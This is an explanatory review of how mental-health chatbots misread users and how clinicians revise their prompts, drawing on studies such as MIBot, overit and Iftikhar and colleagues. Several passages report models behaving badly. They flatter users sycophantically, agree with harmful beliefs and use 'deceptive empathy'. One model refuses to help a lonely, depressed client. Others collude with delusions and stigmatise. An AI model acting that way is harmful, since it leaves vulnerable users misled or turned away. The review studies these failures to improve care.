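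A model can make correction easier from the start by wording its guess tentatively, as Zilcha-Mano and colleagues advise human therapists to do. It might tell Ines, "I may have this wrong, but it sounds as if you're unhappy with what you've written." She can then disagree without feeling that she is contradicting an expert, whereas CRBot's "right?" made correction harder. The tentative wording also marks the statement as a guess in the text that the model uses for later replies.

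When a message has two likely meanings, the model can ask which one the person intends. For Ines, it could ask, "Have you not been able to start, or have you written some of it and it doesn't feel like enough?" *PsychEval* (2026) includes a similar example in a prompt for generating counselling dialogues. A patient feels uneasy when ill at home but says that colds at school never had this effect, so the counsellor checks whether the worry arises only at home. According to the prompt's notes, clients find it easier to give a definite answer when the choice is clear. The example is part of the prompt's design and doesn't test whether the question works.

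*PsyProbe* (2026) provides some evidence from counselling dialogue. It presents a system that records information about a user, looks for gaps and asks follow-up questions. In evaluations by users and counsellors, the system asked questions about as often as human counsellors do, and its understanding of the core issue improved. These results suggest fewer misreadings, although they don't measure misreadings directly.

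A model can also summarise what it has understood and invite correction. This gives the user one short text to check and repeats earlier details at the end of the conversation, where the model is more likely to use them. Laban and Hayashi found that models summarising documents in eight-turn conversations gave 20% of their citations to material from the last turn, but only 8% to material from the second and third. The summary should keep to the user's own words as far as possible, and "What have I got wrong?" is a better final question than "Is that right?" The summary also needs to come early. *PsychEval*'s prompt leaves the closing summary until at least 25 exchanges have passed, by which time Ines could have spent the whole session on the wrong thought.

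If a conversation has gone badly wrong, it may be better to start again. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and take the result into a new conversation. A mental health app could do this without making the user repeat a painful story, by keeping a corrected summary and removing the model's earlier replies from the context. The user needs to check the summary first, or the model's misreading will carry over into the new conversation.

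Removing the old replies may matter even when the model has identified its mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that, in tests on an arithmetic puzzle, a wrong draft could still pull a model's reasoning towards it after the model had correctly labelled it wrong. Accuracy partly recovered for models in the Nemotron family, and was sometimes better than with no draft, but it remained much worse for GPT-OSS-20B. A chatbot that apologises for misunderstanding may therefore return to the same idea a few messages later.

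### When questions do harm

Clarifying questions from an AI assistant can make people less careful about the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions. Some of its answers then broke a requirement stated in the participant's instructions. For instance, an answer could meet someone's wish for professional lock fitting but miss the one-week deadline.

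Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to let an error through when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about.

The same thing could happen in therapy, though therapy is very different from choosing a lock. After Ines answers a thoughtful question about her essay, she may assume that the model has understood her answer. It would be safer for the model to then briefly state what it took from her answer, so that she can correct any mistake.

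Questions also take effort to answer. Garcia and colleagues point out that people in an acute crisis may be unable to describe their state of mind or tell which details matter, and that pressing them to explain can increase their distress. Several questions in a row may also feel like an interrogation, especially to someone who is already giving short replies. A reasonable rule is to ask only when the possible answers would lead to different next steps. Asking Ines whether she has started her essay meets this rule, but asking for its title probably doesn't.

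### The chance of an unrepaired misreading

A simple formula shows how much repair could matter over a whole session. Let p be the chance that the model misreads the user on any one turn, r the proportion of misreadings that the user or model repairs, and n the number of turns. The chance that a turn leaves an unrepaired misreading is p(1 − r), so the chance that it does not is 1 − p(1 − r). If the turns are independent, multiplying this by itself n times gives the chance that the whole session escapes. The chance of at least one unrepaired misreading is therefore:

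1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^n

Suppose that p is 5%. This value and the values of r are assumptions, since Wang and colleagues did not count CRBot's misreadings. Eight turns is about the length of an average CRBot conversation.

| Misreadings repaired (r) | 8 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 64% |
| 50% | 18% | 40% |
| 80% | 8% | 18% |

Even a fairly low rate of misreading would affect a third of short sessions if nobody repaired the misreadings. Repairing half of them has the same effect in the formula as preventing half, but prevention is better in practice because a misreading may waste several turns before anyone repairs it.

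Treating turns as independent is a simplification, because the studies of earlier errors suggest that one misreading makes another more likely. This dependence doesn't change the chance of a first misreading in a session, but sessions that go wrong may contain several misreadings.

The model may also misread some users more often than others. If it misreads 10% of users on 30% of turns and everyone else on about 2%, the average is still 5%. Without repair, the chance of at least one misreading in eight turns is then 94% for the first group and about 16% for the others. Across all users it is 24%, lower than the 34% in the table, even though one user in ten would be misread in almost every session. If Garcia and colleagues are right, those users are likely to include some of the people who are most unwell.

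## Writing and revising the instructions with clinicians

Changing the system prompt can reduce misreadings and make repair more likely, and it is much cheaper than retraining a model. The instructions are in ordinary language, so a clinician with no technical training can write and criticise them. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers and clinicians in Toronto developed MIBot, a chatbot for smokers. Its first prompt had three short instructions and relied on whatever the model had already learned about motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The final prompt had 13 numbered points, several with lists of their own.

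### What the instructions contain

A prompt usually opens with the model's role and its limits. In MIBot's prompt, the model is a skilled motivational interviewing counsellor and must not give advice without permission. Limits are easier to follow and test when they name a particular act, so "do not recommend medication" is clearer than "stay within your competence".

The therapeutic method often takes up the most space in the instructions. The clinicians on the MIBot team noted that a smoker who has to plan too early may turn away from change, so five of the 13 points concern when and how to start planning. These points list signs that a smoker may be ready, such as asking about next steps or making fewer arguments for continuing to smoke. The model must then ask whether there is anything else to discuss, summarise the conversation and ask permission before it starts planning.

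Example dialogues, like the ten in CRBot's prompt, can teach the model what is hard to put into a rule, but the model may also copy patterns the clinicians didn't mean to teach. If a distorted thought is found by the fourth message in every example, the model may start finding one that early too. MIBot's prompt has no example dialogues.

Rules about uncertainty matter most when the model misreads a client. Early versions of MIBot sometimes assumed too much about how people smoked, so the team added a line telling the model that it doesn't know anything about the client's nicotine use yet. Another line tells it to return to exploring if the client seems hesitant or defensive. However, the same prompt bans phrases such as "It sounds like" and "It seems like". The ban may make replies less repetitive, but it also rules out tentative wording that could help users correct a misreading. A team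 working on cognitive restructuring might do better to keep these phrases.

Crisis rules set out which signs end the ordinary conversation, what the user then sees and whom the software notifies. Developers often have separate software apply these rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the model following one instruction among dozens. MIBot also had a second model that checked its replies for encouragement to self-harm or to keep smoking. If the checker flagged a reply, the software generated another, up to five times. In the study, the software always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts.

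### The layers of MIND-SAFE

*A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (Boit and Patil, 2025) proposes an arrangement of these parts called MIND-SAFE, in which the system prompt is one of several layers. An example message helps show what the other layers do. Suppose Ines, the imaginary student who can't start her essay, types that she is stressed and hasn't got enough done.

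The input layer checks for signs of acute danger, using a list of phrases and a small program that scores risk. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software starts an emergency response instead of sending the message to the language model. Ines's message would presumably reach the model.

The next layer estimates what Ines wants and how she feels, which helps to choose a technique. Negative self-talk might lead to cognitive restructuring, while a request for motivation might lead to behavioural activation, a treatment that helps people return to activities they find enjoyable or meaningful. Her message could suggest either. If the estimate is wrong, the session may be directed at the wrong problem before the language model writes anything.

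A database then supplies summary notes about the user from earlier conversations. It stores these instead of full transcripts, which protects privacy. One of Boit and Patil's examples is a note that the user tends to show social anxiety. If such a note is wrong, the same misreading could recur in every later session, and its source would be hard to trace without the original conversation.

The dialogue manager builds the model's input from a system prompt that therapists helped to design, the recent messages, the notes and, where useful, passages from a library of verified psychological strategies. A filter then checks the model's reply for harsh or commanding language, information about lethal means and other banned content. The software can replace a bad reply with a new one or with a safe standard text. Therapists regularly review anonymised conversations, and their findings lead to changes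 in the prompts.

Boit and Patil propose MIND-SAFE but leave testing it to future research. They suggest comparing a chatbot with all the layers to one with only the risk detection and the final filter, so that everyone in the study has basic protection. The comparison would show whether the middle layers improve trust, the therapeutic alliance and the relevance of replies. Counting how often the chatbot misreads a user's problem would also be useful, because a kind and harmless reply to the wrong problem would pass the filter.

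### Why developers split a long protocol into phases

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) gives two reasons for not putting a whole therapeutic protocol into one prompt. First, models follow instructions less reliably as their number grows, especially those in the middle of a long text. Second, models are prone to sycophancy, so a model that has to both comfort users and challenge their beliefs tends to favor comforting them.

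Their chatbot, *overit*, therefore gives the model a shared base prompt and the instructions for one phase at a time.

| Phase | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Context gathering | Ask open questions about the breakup and listen for limiting beliefs, such as "I'm not good enough" |
| Belief exploration | Identify at least one such belief and begin to explore the evidence for and against it |
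| Counterfactual generation | Use "what if" questions to help the user consider another explanation |
| Integration and closure | Ask what feels different, then end warmly and clearly |

The software calls the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice at every turn. The first call writes the reply, using the phase instructions, the conversation so far and the user's answers to a questionnaire. The second reads the last three exchanges and checks whether five milestones have been met: the conversation has identified a core limiting belief, it has challenged that belief, the user has seriously considered another interpretation, the user has put a new insight into words, and the conversation has come to a natural close. The model therefore doesn't have to assess its own progress while writing the reply.

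Most phases end after a set number of turns, and the session stops at 18. But the conversation can't leave the second phase until the checker has found a core limiting belief. This prevents the model from offering alternatives to a belief that nobody has stated yet, but it doesn't ensure that the belief is the right one. A woman whose partner lied to her for years may believe, correctly, that he treated her badly, and a model instructed to find a limiting belief may pick that one. CRBot made a similar mistake with anger. The checker might not catch the error, because it runs on the same model and reads only the latest exchanges.

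Dividing a session into phases doesn't guarantee that the model covers everything. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, tested Cady, a chatbot for young people with depression, on a seven-phase session of behavioural activation. Cady had a mechanism meant to make it finish each phase before starting the next, but in 48 test conversations it left out the discussion of obstacles three times and failed to begin the phase on rewards three times.

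### What the breakup trial found

Menzel and colleagues tested *overit* in a randomised trial with 254 adults in the United States and United Kingdom. They assigned 121 people to questionnaires and one session with the chatbot, which typically lasted about 20 minutes, and 133 to questionnaires only. The main outcome was the score on a 16-item breakup distress scale a week later. Both groups began at about 35 or 36 points.

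Among the 171 people who completed the follow-up, distress fell by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. In the main analysis, which also used the starting scores of people who dropped out, distress fell 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.7.

After about five weeks, the gap had narrowed. Distress was 9.8 points below its starting level in the chatbot group and 7.3 points below in the control group. The chatbot group had kept its gains while the control group continued to recover, so the session may have sped up a recovery already under way. This later analysis was exploratory and included only people who had finished the survey on the first day.

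The trial is good evidence that people did better with the session than with questionnaires alone. It can't show that the phases or the second call helped, because the control group had no conversation. A chatbot that simply listened might have done as well. The chatbot group also saw a "breakup recovery score" based on their answers, which could have affected their later answers. A third of participants missed the one-week follow-up, and on average the breakup had happened nearly 18 months earlier. Menzel and colleagues recommend a comparison with a supportive chatbot that doesn't challenge beliefs, which would be a much better test of *overit*'s instructions.

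### The revision cycle

Even a carefully written prompt will fail in ways its writers didn't expect, so revising it matters as much as writing the first draft. Few published projects document a full cycle of revision, but the steps are fairly simple.

Clinicians start by defining what the chatbot should and shouldn't do, specifically enough that two people reading the same transcript could agree on whether it complied. For example, "ask permission before giving advice" and "do not offer a replacement thought until the user has confirmed the original one" are much easier to score than "be empathetic".

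The team then tests the prompt on simulated clients. Each client needs a history that they share only when asked, because the chatbot is unlikely to misunderstand a client who volunteers everything. The clients should also differ in how ill they are, how much they reveal and how they feel about chatbots.

Clinicians read the conversations and record, for each failure, what went wrong, how serious it was and the message where it began. The starting point matters because a bad homework suggestion at the end of a session may come from a wrong guess in the second message, in which case a new rule about homework wouldn't fix the problem.

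The team makes one change at a time. If it changes five rules at once and the results improve, it can't tell which ones helped or whether one did harm that the others offset. After each change, the team reruns the failed test and all the older tests, because a new rule can break behaviour that used to be fine. It runs each test several times because the model's replies vary.

Once the results are good enough, the team runs a small pilot with real people, who are screened beforehand and have a clinician available. Finally, the team fixes the version by recording the exact prompt, model version and settings together with the test results, so that anyone can later tell which system produced a conversation. Ali and colleagues did part of this by using a single dated version of GPT-4o for all their reported results, and warn that a different model might give different results. When the provider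 replaces a model, the team has to run the tests again even if the prompt has not changed.

### Three documented revisions

The MIBot team tested each prompt by having the model talk with a second copy of itself playing a smoker, and with a researcher playing the same role. Engineers and clinicians reviewed the conversations at meetings every two weeks. Besides the changes to address assumptions and early planning, they made the replies shorter and the language simpler, and told the model to build some rapport before bringing up smoking. They stopped revising when they informally judged the results satisfactory.

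They then tried MIBot on 106 smokers, who rated their confidence that they could quit from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. About 60% became more confident, 28% did not change, and the rest became less confident. There was no control group, and the researchers had chosen people mainly for their low confidence, so some would probably have given a higher rating the second time anyway. The researchers also didn't compare the first prompt with the last, so we don't know how much the clinicians' revisions contributed.

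Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to predict whether people would see a counsellor's replies as high or low quality. The training data came from expert-annotated videos of motivational interviewing, along with extra examples from GPT-4. The researchers then wrote a new prompt using the 17 features that most influenced the classifier's predictions.

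The classifier rated 38.45% of GPT-4's replies as high quality with the original prompt and 46.84% with the new one, compared with 52.69% of human therapists' replies. Unrequested advice, which counted most heavily against a reply, became less common. But GPT-4 raised concerns without permission, directed clients and warned them more often than before, even though the new prompt told it not to, and a team that measured only advice would have missed this.

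The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the rules came from the same classifier that scored the results. One of its 17 features was the number of apostrophes, which it associated with low quality. Using fewer apostrophes is unlikely to help a person in distress, but the new prompt discouraged them, and their use fell by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for unrequested advice.

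Kuhlmeier and colleagues relied on clinicians' judgement instead. They drew a varied sample of 48 from 2,112 possible artificial users, because ten psychotherapists could assess only 48 conversations in the time they had. Eight of the ten were still completing their clinical training. The psychotherapists gave Cady an average of 4.9 out of 7 for overall quality and the top safety rating in 44 of the 48 conversations.

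The therapists' comments on individual parts of the session were more useful for revision. Cady scored 3.9 for explaining why rewards help and 4.0 for telling users to track their activities and mood. One therapist objected to a suggested evening nap because the user might well stay in bed. Others worried about using food as a reward. The original prompt had given Cady only brief guidance on rewards, so the team wrote a more structured explanation that begins with why rewards help people form new habits. The therapists rated Cady before this change, so their ratings can't show whether the new wording worked.

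### A worked example: "maybe"

CRBot tends to treat "maybe" as agreement, which makes a good exercise in revision. The rules and results in this example are all invented. Tom, the imaginary student who keeps rewriting his essay, has reached a replacement thought about his tutor: "She'll find things to criticise, and that doesn't mean I haven't understood it." He answers, "Maybe," and the chatbot moves on to homework.

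The old rule is:

> When the user agrees with the new thought, ask how they could use it this week, then close the session.

This rule doesn't define agreement, and the model counts almost any reply short of a refusal as agreement. The clinicians write two test sets of 20 scripts each, in which the simulated client responds to the new thought with "maybe", "I guess" or "sure". The client's private notes record whether they believe the thought.

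| Hidden reluctance | Real agreement |
|---|---|
| "Maybe." | "Maybe." |
| "I guess. You'd know better than me." | "I guess she did like my argument last time." |
| "Sure, maybe. Anyway, it's due on Friday." | "Maybe I'll just send it tonight and see." |

The bare "Maybe" is in both sets on purpose. No rule can distinguish the two clients from that word alone, so the chatbot has to ask. Three scripts in each set are ambiguous in this way.

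The team runs every script ten times, which gives 200 runs per set. With hidden reluctance, the error is moving on without exploring the doubt. With real agreement, the error is checking for a doubt that isn't there. The first new rule is:

> Treat "maybe", "I guess" and "sure" as doubt. Before going on, ask what makes the new thought hard to believe.

This nearly solves the original problem but creates another. A client who has just decided to send his essay tonight now has to explain why he doesn't believe the thought that persuaded him. He may find this irritating, or start to doubt it after all. So the team tries a narrower rule:

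> If the user answers "maybe", "I guess" or "sure" and adds a reason or plan of their own, continue. Otherwise, ask once which part doesn't fit, and base the next step on the answer.

| Rule | Doubts missed (hidden reluctance) | Needless checks (real agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 164 of 200 (82%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| First new rule | 18 of 200 (9%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Narrower rule | 30 of 200 (15%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

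Most of the remaining needless checks follow a reply of just "Maybe". The doubts the model misses come mainly from polite clients who repeat a reason the chatbot gave them, which the model mistakes for their own.

The choice between the two new rules depends on how much worse it is to miss a doubt than to ask an unnecessary question. Suppose half of the people who answer "maybe" are reluctant. For every 100 such answers, the narrower rule misses three more doubts than the first new rule but avoids 22 unnecessary questions. The first new rule is therefore better only if a missed doubt is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary question. The clinicians need to make that judgement, since it depends on what happens to people who leave with a thought they don't believe.

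When the team reruns the older tests, it finds another problem. In one test, the client says "maybe later" because she wants to stop for the day, and the chatbot asks which part doesn't fit. The team adds an exception for people who want to end the conversation and runs all the tests again.

Suppose a later version misses no doubts in 300 runs with hidden reluctance. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate of around 1% is still plausible. In a service with 1,100 conversations a day, about the size of Grow Therapy's, one in ten conversations might include a hesitant "maybe". An error rate of 1% would then mean roughly one missed doubt a day.

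The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but 15 runs of the same 20 scripts are not. If each script gave the same result every time, the team would effectively have only 20 tests, and the true error rate across similar situations could be as high as 14%. The team will usually learn more from new scripts than from rerunning old ones. It also helps to hide some scripts from the people who edit the prompt, so that they can't write rules that suit only the examples they have seen.

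In the pilot, the team can ask participants after each session to rate how strongly they believe the replacement thought, from 0 to 100. If someone who typed "maybe" gives a rating of 15, that is a fairly clear sign they didn't mean yes.

### Weaknesses of simulated clients

Tests with simulated clients can miss the failures they are meant to detect. The psychotherapists who assessed Cady rated its artificial users only 3.75 out of 7 for authenticity. They mainly complained that these users cooperated too readily and accepted suggestions that a depressed patient would often turn down. Testing with such users would not show how a chatbot responds to a reluctant "maybe". The psychotherapists found users with negative attitudes towards chatbots more realistic, rating them 4.2 on average, compared with 3.3 for those with positive attitudes.

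In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 83 client profiles from real smokers' conversations with MIBot and tested three chatbot counsellors on two kinds of simulated client. The simpler kind had the full profile from the start and could reveal any of it. The other kind, Evoke-Sim, revealed at most one of its reasons for or against quitting per turn, and only when the counsellor asked in a suitable way. It could also refuse to answer, or end the conversation if the counsellor pushed too early for a commitment.

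The table shows how often each counsellor brought the client to commit to change after discussing possible next steps.

| Counsellor | Simpler clients | Evoke-Sim clients |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately pushy and confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke, designed for this task | 100% | 99% |

A counsellor that the researchers had designed to be bad did almost as well as MIBot with the simpler clients. A team that tested its prompts on those clients could easily have approved a harmful one.

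MI-Evoke's 99% should be read with some caution, because that counsellor received the same signals about the client's progress that controlled the simulation, and no chatbot has this information about a real person. Evoke-Sim's rules also come from motivational interviewing theory, so a high score shows that a counsellor follows the theory, but real smokers may not always behave as it predicts.

Simulated clients also make things up. With MIBot as the counsellor, the simpler clients invented facts in 55% of their turns and Evoke-Sim clients in 47%. The same check flagged 7% of real smokers' turns. Invented facts are a particular problem in tests for misreading, because the clinicians judge the chatbot against the client's profile. If the client makes up a divorce, the chatbot may respond sensibly to it and still seem to have misunderstood.

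### Checking LLM judges against people

Clinicians don't have time to read thousands of test conversations, so an LLM judge usually scores most of them. Its scores may depend partly on how cooperative the simulated client is. One judge in Zhu and colleagues' study rated how well counsellors encouraged clients to talk about change. It gave the confrontational counsellor 3.9 out of 5 with the simpler clients and 1.1 with Evoke-Sim. The counsellor had the same instructions both times, so the simpler clients' cooperation probably raised its score. A judge can also make the same mistakes as the chatbot, such as missing that "maybe" meant no, particularly if both run on the same model. For the "maybe" tests, the judge should therefore be given the client's private notes, which the chatbot doesn't have.

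Ali and colleagues compared their automatic scoring system with human labelling. The system sorts the counsellor's statements into types, such as questions and reflections, and the client's statements by whether they favour change. Two expert clinicians and two other team members labelled ten of the 106 conversations by hand, a total of 821 statements. Agreement was 0.68 for the counsellor's statements and 0.67 for the client's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By convention, this counts as substantial agreement.

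By this measure, 98% of MIBot's statements were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. But the categories cover only the type of statement the counsellor made, so a reflection can count as consistent even when it reflects the wrong worry. Testing whether a judge can detect such misreadings requires clinicians to label them.

Overall agreement can also be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose clinicians find misreadings in 10 of 200 conversations. A judge that approves every conversation would agree with them 95% of the time and catch none of the failures. The team learns more from how many of the ten failures the judge caught and how many of the 190 good conversations it wrongly flagged. Ten failures are too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should add more conversations with known misreadings to the sample.

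The clinicians should also give their ratings before they see the judge's, or its score may influence theirs. When the ratings differ, it's worth rereading the conversation, because an ambiguous line in the rubric may be the cause. The team can then revise the rubric much as it revises the chatbot's prompt, and should repeat the comparison whenever the rubric or the judge's model changes.

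## What better instructions do not fix

Prompt revision may be able to correct how CRBot handles "maybe". Several studies offer evidence on whether enough revision could correct everything else, and whether a well-written system prompt is safeguard enough, although they differ a good deal in how carefully the instructions were written.

### Eighteen months of rewriting prompts

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, followed seven peer counsellors from May 2023 to October 2024. The counsellors were trained in CBT techniques and worked for an online platform that offers support by text. They wrote prompts designed to make a model lead a whole CBT session, tried them on themselves in 110 sessions, and rewrote them as they found faults. They used GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, and Llama 3.1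 and 3.2. The researchers observed 60 of the counsellors' online meetings and gave no advice on the prompts.

To get an outside opinion, the researchers took public transcripts of sessions with human peer counsellors and replaced the counsellors' replies with ones written by a prompted model. Three licensed clinical psychologists independently reviewed 27 of these simulated sessions. The researchers kept the clients' original messages, so clients could not correct the model when it misread them, even though a correction might have helped it recover.

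The researchers drew 15 risks from both sources and grouped them into five themes. One theme is a lack of contextual adaptation. Across several sessions, the model classed completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, a standard CBT category. In another session, a client from the Global South had broken family rules and was sad to see how much this hurt their mother. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on someone else's actions or words. A psychologist objected that this ignored the client's culture, religion and values. The model also seems to have misread the client's sadness about their mother's pain as a worry about self-esteem.

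Poor therapeutic collaboration covers replies so long that the session became a lecture, solutions offered before the model had asked any questions, and agreement with harmful beliefs. One client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model replied that this was a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the reply made things worse, because a therapist would have helped her examine the belief. Other replies wrongly suggested that users were causing their own distress, which the researchers call gaslighting.

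"Deceptive empathy" here means phrases that imply a person with feelings wrote them. A model told a client whose mother had died, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." The psychologists feared that lonely users would come to rely on the model as if it were a real friend.

The theme of unfair discrimination came from the peer counsellors' own sessions. One counsellor found that messages about a woman who had harmed someone often triggered warnings about the platform's terms, while a similar message about a man did not. A message about shame over a ritual in a minority faith also triggered a warning. The researchers could not tell whether the model or the platform's moderation software caused the warnings. If it was the moderation software, no system prompt could have prevented them, because that software runs separately from the model.

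The last theme, lack of safety and crisis management, includes a case in which a client wrote that they felt lonely and depressed. The model replied that it couldn't help and that the client should talk to someone who could. The client had already mentioned being rejected, and a psychologist saw the reply as another rejection. The theme also includes the model's mistakes, which are riskier for the many users who don't know enough to correct them. One peer counsellor said the model still made quite a few mistakes, but that they knew enough to steer it back.

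Iftikhar and colleagues report that the risks persisted across models and prompting strategies. This is good evidence that serious faults remained after a long effort by trained people. But the paper gives no rates for any model or prompt, so we cannot tell how many faults that effort removed. The last prompts may have produced far fewer lectures than the first.

### A rule the models had and still broke

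In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave models explicit rules and checked whether the models followed them. They condensed ten clinical guides and therapy manuals, mostly American, into a system prompt of about 230 words. In it, they told the model that it was an expert therapist and that a therapist should not stigmatise a client, collude with delusions, enable suicidal thoughts, reinforce hallucinations or enable mania.

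The models were GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2. The researchers sent them ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and scored each reply with a yes-or-no question. In one message, the client wonders why everyone is behaving so normally "when I know I'm actually dead". A reply passed if it told the client that they were probably alive. Every model's reply failed, although all of them invited the client to say more.

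GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models gave appropriate replies less than 80% of the time overall, while sixteen American therapists who answered the same messages did so 93% of the time. The models did well on mania, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama passed only about 45% of the tests on delusions. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones from the same family.

Moore and colleagues say that the prompt dramatically improved the models' performance, but some failures remained even though it told the models not to collude with delusions. To follow that rule, a model has to recognise a delusion and then work out how to respond without colluding, and the prompt didn't explain how to do either.

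A clinician could add a narrower instruction, such as "If the client says something that cannot be true, gently say so." That would probably fix this test, but it could also lead the model to misread figures of speech and reassure people that they are alive when they say they are "dead inside" or "dead when my mother finds out." The instruction would not help the imaginary patient who believes a cartel is after him, because that could be true. Each case needs its own tests, as "maybe" did.

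The same study measured stigma. The models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, and answered survey questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama 75%, though no model showed stigma towards the people with ordinary troubles. With one exception, the prompt reduced stigma or left it unchanged. These survey answers are weaker evidence than the replies to clients because, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, they may not predict how a model treats the person it is talking to.

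### From too much advice to too many questions

Most people who confide in a chatbot use one with no therapeutic instructions. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) compared 17 licensed therapists with seven such chatbots. The chatbots, as they were in May 2024, included GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion apps Replika and Pi. The therapists and chatbots all responded to the same two scripted clients, one torn between his girlfriend and his parents, the other depressed and socially anxious. The table gives the average for each therapist or chatbot over both conversations.

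| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The therapists thought the chatbots' advice was generic because the chatbots had asked too few questions. One therapist said that nobody knew whether the client had met his girlfriend the night before or three years earlier. The obvious change to the prompt is to tell the model to write shorter replies and ask more questions.

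Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, used a prompt of that kind, written with clinicians, on three newer models (GPT 5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2). They sorted what therapists do into ten moves, drawing on the inventory of interventions that Scholich and colleagues used. Five licensed psychologists, none of whom had designed the categories, labelled 868 turns by human therapists in 19 transcripts, mostly of CBT and related treatments. An automatic classifier then labelled the rest, and it agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

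The researchers had the models read real sessions up to a certain point and write the therapist's next turn. They also had the models lead whole sessions with a simulated client. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | What the therapist does | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
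| Inquiry | Asks for information or detail | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or summarises | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | Offers a new meaning or cause | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Action planning | Agrees a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Challenge | Tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
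| Support for change | Strengthens hope or motivation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Goal setting | Agrees what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Process alignment | Adjusts or repairs how the two are working | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In one session, a client said they had felt very low and anxious since their marriage ended. The human therapist suggested starting with the depression. Of the models' 16 replies, 14 consisted only of another question, such as how long ago the divorce was. In another session, the client agreed to go back to setting pay rates at work, a task they had been avoiding. The therapist immediately began an exercise in which the client pictured announcing the new rates. Of the models' 18 replies, 16 consisted only of a question, such as what first went through the client's head when a rate had to be set.

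How often the models helped clients build skills depended on the test. When a therapist had already started an exercise, the models continued it, and their rate of skill building looked close to a human therapist's. When the models led the session themselves, they almost never started an exercise. A client could spend an hour exploring an unhelpful thought with such a model without practising a skill.

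Models leading their own sessions offered interpretations (new meanings or causes) about four times as often as the human therapists did, which gives them more chances to misread someone. The models seldom used process alignment, which includes admitting a misunderstanding. But the psychologists often disagreed about which turns counted as process alignment, so this finding is unreliable.

Baldo and colleagues suggest that the constant questioning may come from how companies train assistants. The prompt is another possible cause. It limited the model to two sentences and one act per turn, and the acts it listed were asking a question, reflecting or proposing a focus. Teaching a skill was not among them. The prompt also told the model to explore specifics and that a single question was a valid turn. The chatbots of 2024 had no such prompt and asked too few questions, though they were different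 models answering different clients. A team that had read only Scholich and colleagues could easily have written these instructions, and would have replaced too little questioning with too much.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing speech with text. The human sessions were spoken, and the classifier counted a therapist's lone "okay" as shared understanding. People often say "okay" while listening, but a chatbot would seem rude if that were its whole reply.

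### Listing the moves and offering them as tools

The researchers then tried to make the models behave more like the therapists. In one version, they added the ten therapeutic moves and their descriptions to the system prompt. In another, they offered the moves as tools, and the model had to call at least one before every reply. Tools are normally functions that a model can call to do something such as search the web or run code, but here they represented the moves.

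The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between how often each model and the human therapists used each move. A lower figure means a closer match.

| Model | Original prompt | Moves listed in the prompt | Moves offered as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

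On average, the list closed about 7% of the gap and the tools closed 47%. The effect of the tools varied widely between models, cutting GPT's gap by three quarters but Claude's by only a fifth.

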